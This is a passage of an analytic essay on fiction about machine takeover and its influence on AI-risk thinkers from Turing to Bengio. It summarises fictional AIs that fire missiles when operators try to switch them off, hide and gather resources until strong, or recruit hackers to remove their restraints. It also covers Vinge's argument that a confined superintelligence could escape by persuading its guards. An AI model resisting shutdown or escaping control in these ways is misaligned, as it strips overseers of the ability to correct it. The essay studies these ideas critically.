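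Erythrina later explains that the Mailman was a National Security Agency research project meant to protect government systems. The agency left it running by mistake, and it slowly grew. It could not imitate a person in live conversation, so it replied slowly to every message. Vinge's machine is therefore dangerous while it is still slower than a human at some things, and its slowness misleads the investigators about where to look. Pollack and Erythrina briefly hold as much power as the Mailman had and are tempted to keep it.

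In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), governments expect trouble from AI, so they have set up the Turing police to destroy any AI that tries to make itself smarter. Every AI has a device attached for this purpose. A member of the rich family that owns an AI called Wintermute gave it a compulsion to unite with a second AI, Neuromancer. Wintermute cannot remove its own restraints, so it arranges for Case, a ruined hacker, to break in and remove them. Case's employers repair his damaged nerves and put sacs of poison in his blood vessels to keep him obedient.

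The police work out what is happening and arrest Case in a space resort, but the resort is full of machines that Wintermute can control, and it kills them. Case completes the break-in and the two AIs merge. The new being extends through the entire network and could probably do what it liked with humanity. It tells Case that nothing much has changed and that it has found another of its kind near a different star. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the freed AIs choose to appear as voodoo gods in the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986).

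### Skynet

The best-known machine of the period, Skynet in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), is an AI defence network that already controls its weapons. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) recounts how Skynet turns against humanity and starts a nuclear war. It later sends a killer robot back in time to prevent the birth of the man who leads the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier from that future, explains that the military trusted its new computers to run everything. The computers "got smart", saw all people as a threat, including those on their own side, and decided on extermination in a microsecond.

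EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* says Skynet gained self-awareness, an explanation that comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In that film, bombers fitted with new computers fly without crews and have a perfect record, so the government removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet starts work on 4 August 1997, learns very quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows Russia's retaliation will kill its enemies in America.

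This second account is better than the first because the government's decision follows from good results and Skynet has an immediate reason to attack. Like Colossus, Skynet also turns the other side's arsenal on its own makers, but it doesn't need a partner because it can rely on Russia to shoot back. But Cameron never explains why Skynet wants to go on existing, or how it survives the war it starts, beyond having Reese mention automated factories. P-1, by contrast, realised that it depended on electricity and on people to maintain it.

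### Golem XIV refuses

In 1959, a Lem character predicted that strategy machines would never stop demanding to be made bigger, but in *Golem XIV* (1981) Lem imagined them losing interest in strategy. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent strategic computers at enormous cost, and the most advanced ones will not cooperate. One announces that it does not care about the Pentagon's doctrine or America's place in the world, even when officials threaten to dismantle it. Golem XIV considers war trivial compared with questions about existence and recommends universal disarmament. It lectures human audiences about evolution and the limits of reason, and eventually stops speaking to them.

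Lem thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would examine the purposes its makers had given it and might drop them. If so, Skynet might have lost interest in defence before firing any weapons. But such a machine can also stop caring about people, and Lem's Golem is harmless mainly because it wants nothing that people have.

### What self-awareness leaves out

The stories in which a machine does gain dangerous power differ in how long people have to notice:

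| Story | Motive | Route to power | Speed | When people could still have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) | None beyond a newborn's experiments | Satellites join up the telephone exchanges, which already reach everything else | Less than a day | Before they connected the satellites |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | To survive and find more storage | It breaks into computers, hides, and pays people to help | About three years | On the first day, if Burgess had raised the alarm |
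| *True Names* (1981) | Unclear, though its makers built it to protect government systems | It recruits hackers | Slow, unnoticed growth | When the research project ended |
| *Neuromancer* (1984) | A built-in compulsion to join its other half | It hires and blackmails criminals | Long preparation, then a single break-in | When the police caught Case |
| *The Terminator* and its 1991 sequel | To remove a threat to itself | The government gives it the weapons | 25 days from start to attack | Before it went into service |

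Ryan explains the most, showing where P-1's aims come from, how it gets each new ability, and why the one person who knows about it keeps quiet. Vinge and Gibson explain the route to power nearly as carefully. Clarke and Cameron rely on a moment of awakening, after which the machine has new abilities and wishes.

The physicist David Deutsch objects to treating self-awareness as a special threshold. He considers its simple form, recognising oneself in a mirror, a trivial and fairly useless ability. A machine with general intelligence would be aware of itself, he argues, but only because it could be aware of all kinds of things. On this view, self-awareness is a by-product of the abilities that might make a machine dangerous, and saying that Skynet became self-aware does not explain why it values its existence or what it would do to protect it.

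In Cameron's plot, Skynet needs only a little self-knowledge, enough to understand that its operators are about to switch it off. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger before its battery runs out already has nearly that much.

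## Did the scientists who first warned of machine takeover draw on fiction?

Several of the scientists who first warned that machines might take control had read stories about it, and some of them said so. It is harder to tell how much the stories influenced their warnings. A scientist may cite a story to illustrate an idea he had on his own. If he says the story gave him the idea, that is better evidence of influence, although people often misremember where their ideas came from. If his argument merely resembles a story's plot and he never mentions the story, he may not have read it.

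### Turing and *Erewhon*

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed to build a fairly simple machine and educate it. A schoolmaster who did not know how it worked would type remarks to it and teach it games such as chess and Go. He would have two keys, one representing pleasure and one pain. The machine would record its choices and their results, and would look up similar situations before choosing again. Late in its education, it might investigate its own method of choosing and find a better one.

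Turing thought that such machines, if they existed, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

Turing gave his own reasons for expecting machines to overtake people, but he left the takeover itself to Butler, so a listener who did not know the novel *Erewhon* would not have learned how it might happen. Turing had already listed "The Book of the Machines", a part of the novel, in the bibliography of his best-known paper on machine intelligence, published in 1950. His mother recalled that he was especially fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and she thought it may have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Although this was only her guess, Turing is one of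 the clearest cases of a scientist who cited a story and was probably inspired by it.

It is unclear how serious Turing was about the ending of his 1951 talk. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed it as the stuff of comic strips, and a friend remembered that Turing often mixed jokes with things he meant. The joke was also aimed at intellectuals, whom Turing had been teasing for years. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he predicted that the computer would take over the work of both its "servants", who fed it cards, and its "masters", who planned its programs. He said the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding them with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectuals were as unwilling as anyone to admit that a machine could rival them, and had more to lose. In the 1951 talk, he again said that opposition would come from intellectuals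 afraid of losing their jobs.

So the passage is probably ironic, but meant to make a point. Turing liked the idea of machines humbling people who thought their intelligence entitled them to a superior position, and Butler, a satirist, suited that purpose. He did not necessarily think a takeover impossible, though. In another broadcast that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" but would still feel greatly humbled. He added that the danger could certainly cause anxiety, though he dated it only to within the next thousand years.

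### Wiener's magic wishes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He illustrated his warnings about machines with older stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish on a dried paw for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the spell that stops it.

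Wiener used Jacobs's tale in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), and both tales in a 1960 article in the journal *Science* and in his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He argued that a machine may act so fast that nobody can intervene before it has finished, so its makers must be sure they give it the purpose they really want. His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to fire a country's missiles. It would have to train on war games and would learn to win by their rules. If those rules left out something that mattered to the country, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country.

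The couple in "The Monkey's Paw" get what they asked for instead of what they meant, and the apprentice in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" cannot stop what he has started. Wiener worried about machines with both faults. Either fault alone is less dangerous, because a badly chosen purpose does limited harm if somebody can interrupt the machine, and a machine with the right purpose is safe enough even if nobody can interrupt it.

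Arthur Samuel objected to Wiener's comparison of machines with magic. Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did, and Wiener had cited it as evidence that machines can surpass their designers. Samuel replied in *Science* that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will of its own, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This is a good objection to stories in which a computer develops desires of its own, but it does not answer Wiener's warning, because the monkey's paw has no will either and grants a wish that the couple made without realising what it allowed.

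Wiener also discussed an idea from a review of his book *Cybernetics*, published in *Le Monde* in December 1948. The reviewer, a French Dominican friar named Dominique Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information about a whole population, treat politics as a game and predict how people would respond to each move. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every contest. Dubarle's machine resembles the four Machines that plan the world economy in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", but that story appeared in the same year as Wiener's discussion of Dubarle, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

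In 1950 Wiener feared that a group of people would use Dubarle's machine to control everyone else, which is also how people lose their freedom in the history behind Herbert's *Dune*. He considered the machine far too crude to seize power itself. He cited stories throughout and published a few of his own under the name W. Norbert, but by 1960 he was more worried about the machines themselves because he had seen real programs, like Samuel's, learn.

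### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The two played chess and talked about intelligent machines, according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He said it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

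He set out the argument more fully in a paper based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass anyone, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
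4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the last step an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* objects that people in power have talked this way about those they kept uneducated. That comparison works only if the machine has interests that its makers ignore, which Good does not discuss. A more practical problem is that his condition is nearly circular, since people could trust the machine's advice about control only if it were already under control. Its advice would mainly help people control later machines.

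The third step follows almost directly from the definition, but someone first has to build a machine that meets it. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless, because it is easier to produce people in the usual way. Good answered, in a passage that Barrat quotes, that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. This is a guess, since doubling the spending might produce a machine that is only slightly more intelligent.

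The fourth step, like the self-improvement in John W. Campbell's "The Machine", depends on how quickly further improvements become harder. Nick Bostrom later expressed this in a formula,

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and *R*, which he called recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the machine does all the design work itself, so that *O* rises in proportion to *I*. Suppose also that it starts at level 1 and at first gains one level a year. The outcome then depends on what happens to *R*:

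| As the machine gets more intelligent, *R* | Growth of *I* | Level after five years |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to 1/*I* | Faster than exponential | None: the formula gives infinity after one year |
| stays the same | Exponential | About 148 |
| rises in proportion to *I* | Steady | 6 |
| rises in proportion to *I*² | Slower and slower | About 3.3 |

The infinity in the top row means only that the formula stops applying, because the machine would reach physical limits first. In the bottom two rows, the machine keeps improving itself without an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, so he took for granted that difficulty rises more slowly than ability.

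Wilks, an AI researcher, calls Bostrom's formula decorative because nobody has shown how *O* or *R* changes over time. He is right that the formula cannot forecast anything without measurements, but it does show which measurements would matter. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Where Good sets out his argument, he finds it curious that people make the point so seldom "outside of science fiction", and adds that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He does not name Campbell's story, then thirty years old, in that passage. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that his remarks about machines that people will fear, respect and perhaps love deserve emphasis outside science fiction too. He had evidently met the idea in stories, but he does not say he got it there, and he could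 have noticed the resemblance afterwards.

According to Barrat, Good gave a different account of the origin in a 1996 interview. He said that work on artificial neural networks, which imitate the connections between brain cells, had prompted him to write the paper. Barrat dates this to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network, and says the idea of the intelligence explosion emerged two years later. The IBM lecture shows that Good already had the idea in 1959, but its title mentions perceptrons, which still supports his account.

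Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat connects this with the Cold War and with Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where machines had helped to defeat Germany. In 1998 Good wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. In it, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Lem and Cade had made much the same argument about rival powers decades earlier, but nothing suggests that Good, who had lived through the same arms race, took it from them.

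### Two scientists and HAL

Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so their warnings and the film's murderous computer might seem to have a common source.

The evidence about Good is thin. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, reports that Kubrick called on him while making the film, and the online mathematics archive MacTutor says that he advised the director, but neither gives details. A blog by archivists at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, speculates that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. Good had published his argument three years before the film came out, so HAL cannot have inspired it.

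In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, part of an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky recalled his work on the film. Kubrick visited him to learn about computer graphics, which he hoped to use in the film, but later decided that animators could do better. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected their voices to be very good but doubted that they would understand much of what they said. In another part of the interview, *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. He helped with the background but, as far as he recalled, had no say in why HAL kills anyone.

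### Minsky's examples of goals gone wrong

Minsky (1984) mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in one of his own warnings, the epilogue to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. He expected that people would one day tell computers what they wanted and leave the programming to the machines, and he thought this carried serious risks.

Minsky warns that people who let a servant choose the means may discover too late that it has misunderstood their goals. His examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", two of which Wiener had also used. Minsky also argues that people think they have clear goals and merely have trouble expressing them, when the goals themselves are confused. He suggests that a person with three wishes would be tempted to use the first to ask what he wants most. This goes further than Wiener, who assumed that people have a real purpose and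 fail to put it into the machine.

Minsky says the "ultimate risk" is the temptation to build programs that make themselves ever more powerful. With such machines, he writes, one small slip by a designer could be enough "for them to place their goals ahead of ours". He then names four stories. Jack Williamson's robots protect people from themselves, and Colossus decides to save them from an enemy they do not suspect. HAL concludes that people cannot properly appreciate their own mission, and Vinge's Mailman has ambitions of its own.

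Minsky was careless with some details. He gives the author of *Colossus* the wrong initials, and his summary fits that novel poorly, though it does fit a sequel in which Colossus has been preparing to defend the Earth against Martians. His HAL is closer to the film's than to the one in Clarke's novel, which has conflicting orders. None of this weakens his argument, because he stated it before he brought in the stories. The stories illustrate several ways a machine's goals might diverge from people's, including ways that look kind. But they are not evidence that a slight accident would be enough, and Minsky offers little other support for that claim.

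Minsky drew on fiction for more than examples. He wrote a novel, *The Turing Option* (1992), with the science fiction author Harry Harrison. Minsky (1992), introducing some chapters left out of the book, explained that it dealt with the same problems as Asimov's stories, especially how to keep a robot from going insane, openly acknowledging that a fiction writer had worked on them before him. Minsky and Harrison had wanted to show Asimov their drafts, but he was too ill. Minsky also considered borrowing Asimov's word "Robopsychology" as the title of another book.

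### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and also wrote novels. In the 1960s he published a story about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer, and he planned a sequel about a human with the same link. Campbell, who was still a magazine editor, turned the idea down and told Vinge that neither he nor anybody else could write that story.

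In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, an event he called the Singularity, and that nobody could foresee what would follow. He suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps felt its "first concrete impact", because their job was to imagine in detail what technology might do and they increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He was crediting them with noticing that prediction had become impossible, rather than with predicting a takeover.

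Vinge's argument that the Singularity was probably unavoidable rests on competition. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". The wording varies slightly between published versions, but the claim is the same. It is stronger than Cade's claim, because Cade did not say that governments would go on building machines they were terrified of. In the earlier game between two countries, a country that puts the danger of handing over command above one half does better to hold back, whatever its rival does. Vinge could answer that governments approve many small advances, none of which looks very dangerous by itself, and never face one big decision.

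Vinge also thought competition would work against safety measures. If the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to work, he argued, the machine would be clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. This argument does not apply to safety measures that don't reduce performance.

Vinge also rejected the hope, which he attributes to the engineer Eric Drexler, that people could confine such a machine and examine its results before using them. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One of the masters' days would feel to the prisoner like more than 2,700 years, which ought to be enough to plan an escape. But the prisoner might still lack the means to carry out the plan. Wilks makes a related point against Bostrom, that someone with a very fast mind would still turn the pages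 of a telephone directory at normal speed. Vinge's argument works best where the machine can escape by persuading its guards, since persuasion requires only words.

Most of this reasoning comes from outside fiction. Vinge quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion and the mathematician Stan Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity". He criticises Good for stopping too soon, arguing that a machine like the one Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

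### The page that chose a career

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known figure to acknowledge science fiction as an inspiration. He read a great deal of it as a child, and later reported that everything changed when he reached page 47 of Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. There Vinge describes trying to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and finding himself falling "over an abyss". Yudkowsky felt at once that Vinge was right, and knew that "this was how I would be spending the rest of my life". In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the first organisations to study the risks of superintelligence.

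Fiction may have mattered to Yudkowsky mostly because it led him to the book. The passage on page 47 is Vinge's own commentary, and its argument doesn't depend on the stories around it. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, reacted in a very similar way to Good's paragraph, which came from a scientific paper.

The Singularity Institute distanced itself from science fiction, declaring in a summary of its views an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It regarded the robot rebellion, in which machines resent their low status, as science fiction. It took seriously the danger that machines might need the resources people live on and not care what happened to those people. However, an organisation trying to persuade other scientists had good reason to play down any influence from novels, so the statement is not strong evidence that there was none.

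### What AI researchers read

Famous people who mention famous books may not be typical. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They combined the answers with existing evidence and found that literature played a part in how researchers chose their careers and research topics, formed a community, explained their work to others, thought about ethics, and imagined technology and society developing together.

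Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe this as a pilot study meant to prepare for larger ones. Twenty people in one country are enough to show that literature can have each of these effects, but too few to show how common the effects are. The researchers they interviewed also had to rely on memory. And the study cannot show whether stories cause worry about a takeover, because it does not compare people who worry with people who do not.

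There is less evidence about the founders of the field. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, notes that scholars have mostly studied how fiction portrays AI and have seldom asked what the scientists read. Wiscomb's dissertation draws on the papers of Herbert Simon, one of those founders, and concludes that literature had an important influence on his life and work. Simon was optimistic about AI, so reading evidently did not make everyone fear the machines.

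### Influence, independent reasoning or the same war

Wilks makes the strongest claim for influence. He argues that science fiction helped to motivate Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he sees HAL behind Bostrom's picture of a single, supremely able machine with a fixed goal that its human companions do not share. But he admits that Bostrom mentions no science fiction in describing this disaster. The remaining evidence is a loose resemblance, since a single astronaut defeats HAL. Even if Bostrom did get the idea from HAL, that would not refute his argument.

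Good could plausibly have reached his argument without drawing on fiction. It has four short steps, and anyone who wonders what would happen if machines designed machines might reach it quickly, so Campbell and Good could each have worked it out independently. Wiener's worry likewise follows from giving any fast machine an incomplete goal, and he could have explained it without mentioning a monkey's paw.

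Scientists and novelists may also have had similar ideas because they were responding to the same events. Turing and Good had seen machines help to win the Second World War, and Wiener had spent part of it designing ways to aim anti-aircraft guns. After the war, anyone could see that the atomic bomb had made a small mistake potentially fatal to a whole country. This would explain why so many warnings and so many stories about defence computers appeared between the late 1940s and the 1960s, and why Lem, Cade and Vinge all thought that rivalry would prevent anyone from stopping. It cannot explain Butler, Forster or Campbell, who wrote about machine takeover before the bomb or the electronic computer existed.

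All three causes probably contributed, in different proportions. The idea of a takeover appeared first in fiction, and Turing took it from there. The computer and the bomb then gave scientists a reason to take the idea seriously, and the scientists worked out most of the supporting arguments themselves. This history affects how many people can be counted as having reached the same conclusion independently. Yudkowsky's agreement with Vinge is not independent confirmation, because reading Vinge persuaded him. Wiener and Good count for more, because each gave reasons that a reader can check without having read any of the stories.

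## Which plots did later risk writers find plausible, and is a story evidence?

The Singularity Institute wanted rational analysis of AI risk rather than storytelling, but Luke Muehlhauser, who was running it by 2012, gave storytellers credit for some of the analysis. His timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists important early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, up to 1993. Four of its thirteen dated entries begin with a novel, a novelette or a play, and the technical names for the ideas mostly came decades later:

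| Story | Year | Idea that Muehlhauser credits to it | Later technical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | 1921 | Robots could wipe out humanity | Existential risk |
| "With Folded Hands" | 1947 | Machines that follow a simple, kind rule can destroy what people value | Complexity and fragility of value; perverse instantiation |
| *Colossus* | 1966 | A military race for superintelligent machines could hasten a takeover and leave one power in charge | AI race; singleton |
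| *The Shockwave Rider* | 1975 | A program could copy itself from computer to computer | Computer worm |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | 1977 | A program could improve itself, seek survival and resources, and hide until it was strong | Convergent instrumental goals; treacherous turn |

Value is complex because people care about things too varied to fit into a short rule. It is fragile because a rule that leaves out one important thing can ruin the rest. Convergent instrumental goals are aims, like P-1's, that help with almost any other aim.

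Bostrom calls a single world decision-maker a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine, so a singleton is not always an AI takeover and need not be bad. Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes beside Jones's *Colossus*, expected the machine-led nations to dominate the rest. In Jones's novel, two rival machines, Colossus and Guardian, reach the same result by merging into a singleton.

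### Reading later ideas into old plots

Muehlhauser wrote that *Colossus* may depict "a particularly likely scenario". In his summary, the superpowers race to develop superintelligent computers, and one computer improves itself until it can take over the planet. In the novel, though, neither government knows about the other's computer until both are finished, so they cannot be racing. The computers do outgrow their designers' plans, but they gain control together, by firing the missiles they were given.

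The scenario Muehlhauser found likely is therefore closer to Cade's forecast than to Jones's plot, and he gives no argument for it beyond Cade's. An expert's opinion that a plot is likely should not count for much without an argument to support it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, partly because its basic assumptions are vague and some people gain from the excitement.

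Other entries also fit only loosely. Muehlhauser describes the robots in *R.U.R.* as growing in power and intelligence, but they win mainly because people have made and armed millions of them. P-1, in Ryan's novel, is only partly an example of a treacherous turn, and a reader who already knows the phrase will find one there more easily than a reader did in 1977.

A list like this also leaves out the stories that predicted badly. Magazines printed thousands of stories about robots and computers, and some were bound to resemble ideas that researchers later took seriously, so judging how well fiction predicts would require counting the misses too. A reader of the timeline complained that it was "cherry picked" because it left out sceptics, and Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993. Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener, published in *Science* in 1960, is one example,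 but the timeline includes neither man.

*The Terminator* is missing from the timeline for a different reason. Another reader suggested adding it because it is what most people think of when they hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser asked which important new idea it had contributed, and the reader could not name one. By the film's release in 1984, stories about defence computers turning on their makers had existed for nearly twenty years. The film brought the idea to a much larger audience, but the timeline isn't meant to measure that.

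### Film plots beside real accidents

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the same scheme to film plots and real accidents. It classifies each failure by the harm it did and to whom, whether anyone intended it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and when in the product's life the fault arose.

One of their real cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They classify it as physical harm to individuals through negligence, preventable with some difficulty, with faults in design, development and operation. They assign Skynet's war seven of their nine kinds of harm, attribute it to a mixture of negligence and intention, and rate it "preventable with great difficulty". They locate its faults in operation and in the original concept, a stage they added to the usual list to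 ask whether the system should have been built.

Scott and Yampolskiy classify *Colossus* the same way as Skynet for intention, difficulty and stage. Under harm, they list mental, emotional, social and cultural effects but no physical ones, although the computer in the film destroys a Soviet town and has its programmers shot. They admit that some of their judgements are subjective, and they keep reported and hypothetical failures under separate headings.

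The scheme works as a checklist, but its entries mean different things for accidents and for films. Engineers can use records to argue about how hard it would have been to prevent the Therac-25 overdoses. For Skynet they have only the script, and Cameron could have made prevention as easy or as hard as he liked.

Fiction can also distract people from a real case. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a robot with a smiling face that stopped obeying astronauts on the International Space Station. They write that the comparison with HAL was so tempting that it obscured the real risk of a computer failing where people depended on it.

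### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argued that they were drawing general conclusions from a story as if it were an observed case. He had already used the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

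Hardly anybody believes that the films are true, but people may still treat them as evidence. Yudkowsky notes that people who had seen *The Terminator* and its sequel did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet attacks. Yet if someone proposes building a very intelligent machine, others may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war were a historical event. Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character of Vinge's who did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was treating a fictional character as a real person.

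Yudkowsky gives two main reasons why even a careful novelist's future is not a forecast. The novelist has to choose one outcome, rather than spread probability over many, and has to fill it with detail. He parodies a story written as a forecast, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

His other reason is that a detailed future needs a lot of evidence before it is worth discussing. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose the odds against the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds against it are 4 to 1, and it makes sense to ask whether the machines will use capsules. Seven more bits make it about 97 per cent likely. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the question worth asking, and people who start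 from the film ask it without that evidence.

Starting from a film also shapes what people discuss. *The Matrix* suggests a war between humans and machines, so people ask who will win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an engineer could build, or whether early choices would affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks this mostly hurts people who worry about AI, because they have to begin by explaining that they do not mean *The Terminator*.

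Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to someone who names a film to save time and then defends each step of the argument separately. He also allows that an author's choices deserve some weight, though usually not much, as a sign of what the author expects. A novel is evidence for a danger only if authors are more likely to write it when the danger is real. Jones could draw on the Cold War and could have written *Colossus* whether or not a defence computer could ever take over. If such a novel is 10 per cent more likely to appear when the danger is real, a reader who gave the danger a 5 per cent probability should raise that to about 5.5 per cent.

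### The good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used the term "good-story bias" for a way fiction might distort people's expectations. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good plots. His example of a future they would neglect is one in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nothing to replace it, because it would make a poor story.

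Even writers who kill nearly everyone tend to keep a witness, though a real catastrophe could leave no one to describe it. One man survives Čapek's robots, and two people survive the rays in Campbell's "The Last Evolution". Ellison's AM spares five people to torture, and Tezuka makes his hero immortal.

Correcting for this bias means giving less probability to dramatic futures and more to dull ones, and Bostrom thinks the total risk of catastrophe might even rise. That is nearly the opposite of what people who dismiss an AI takeover because it sounds like a film might expect. The correction would make Skynet's war seem less likely and Butler's takeover, in which people spend a little more of each day looking after machines, seem more likely.

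Bostrom supposes that the bias exists but does not measure how much films affect anyone's estimates, so readers cannot tell from his argument how much to correct for it. Dramatic scenarios also sometimes come true. A reader who discounted every future that resembled a thriller would have discounted the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which involved a secret weapons base, a deadline and an exchange of letters between two leaders.

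### Malice, competence and *The Terminator*

In a 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking what to tell students interested in AI. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He said a superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared people in that situation to ants whose hill is flooded for a hydroelectric project, even though the person in charge has nothing against ants.

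This is a good objection to AM, which tortures people because it hates them, but it does not apply to most of the other machines in these stories. Williamson's humanoids wish people well, HAL is trying to complete its mission, and Colossus thinks it is preventing war. All three are dangerous because they are good at pursuing an aim that leaves out something people need. The plot of "With Folded Hands" is close to what Hawking warned about.

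In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, Eden likewise finds that nearly all careful accounts of the risk reject the hostile robot uprising and warn about indifferent machines instead. Critics still attack film plots, and some attribute those plots to researchers who had explicitly rejected them. Eden nonetheless thinks some stories have greatly improved people's understanding of how AI might behave, and he considers the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014) subtler and more rational than Skynet.

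When a new *Terminator* film came out in 2019, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in BBC News' *Why Terminator* that the films did not fit what researchers understood about how AI systems are built. He added that superintelligence was very far off and that the best systems of the day could not even control the body of a mouse.

Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he answers the objection that human-level AI may be decades or centuries away by noting that AI capabilities have accelerated unexpectedly. In an October 2025 interview, described in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, he warned that hyperintelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. He said that systems trained on human language and behaviour might develop their own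 "preservation goals" and so compete with people.

Skynet also wants to survive, but that does not make *The Terminator* a good forecast. Bengio explains how an AI might come to have that goal, and Cameron never does. Bengio no longer thinks superintelligence is far away, but he can still be right that the films misrepresent how AI works.

### How detail makes a future seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well.

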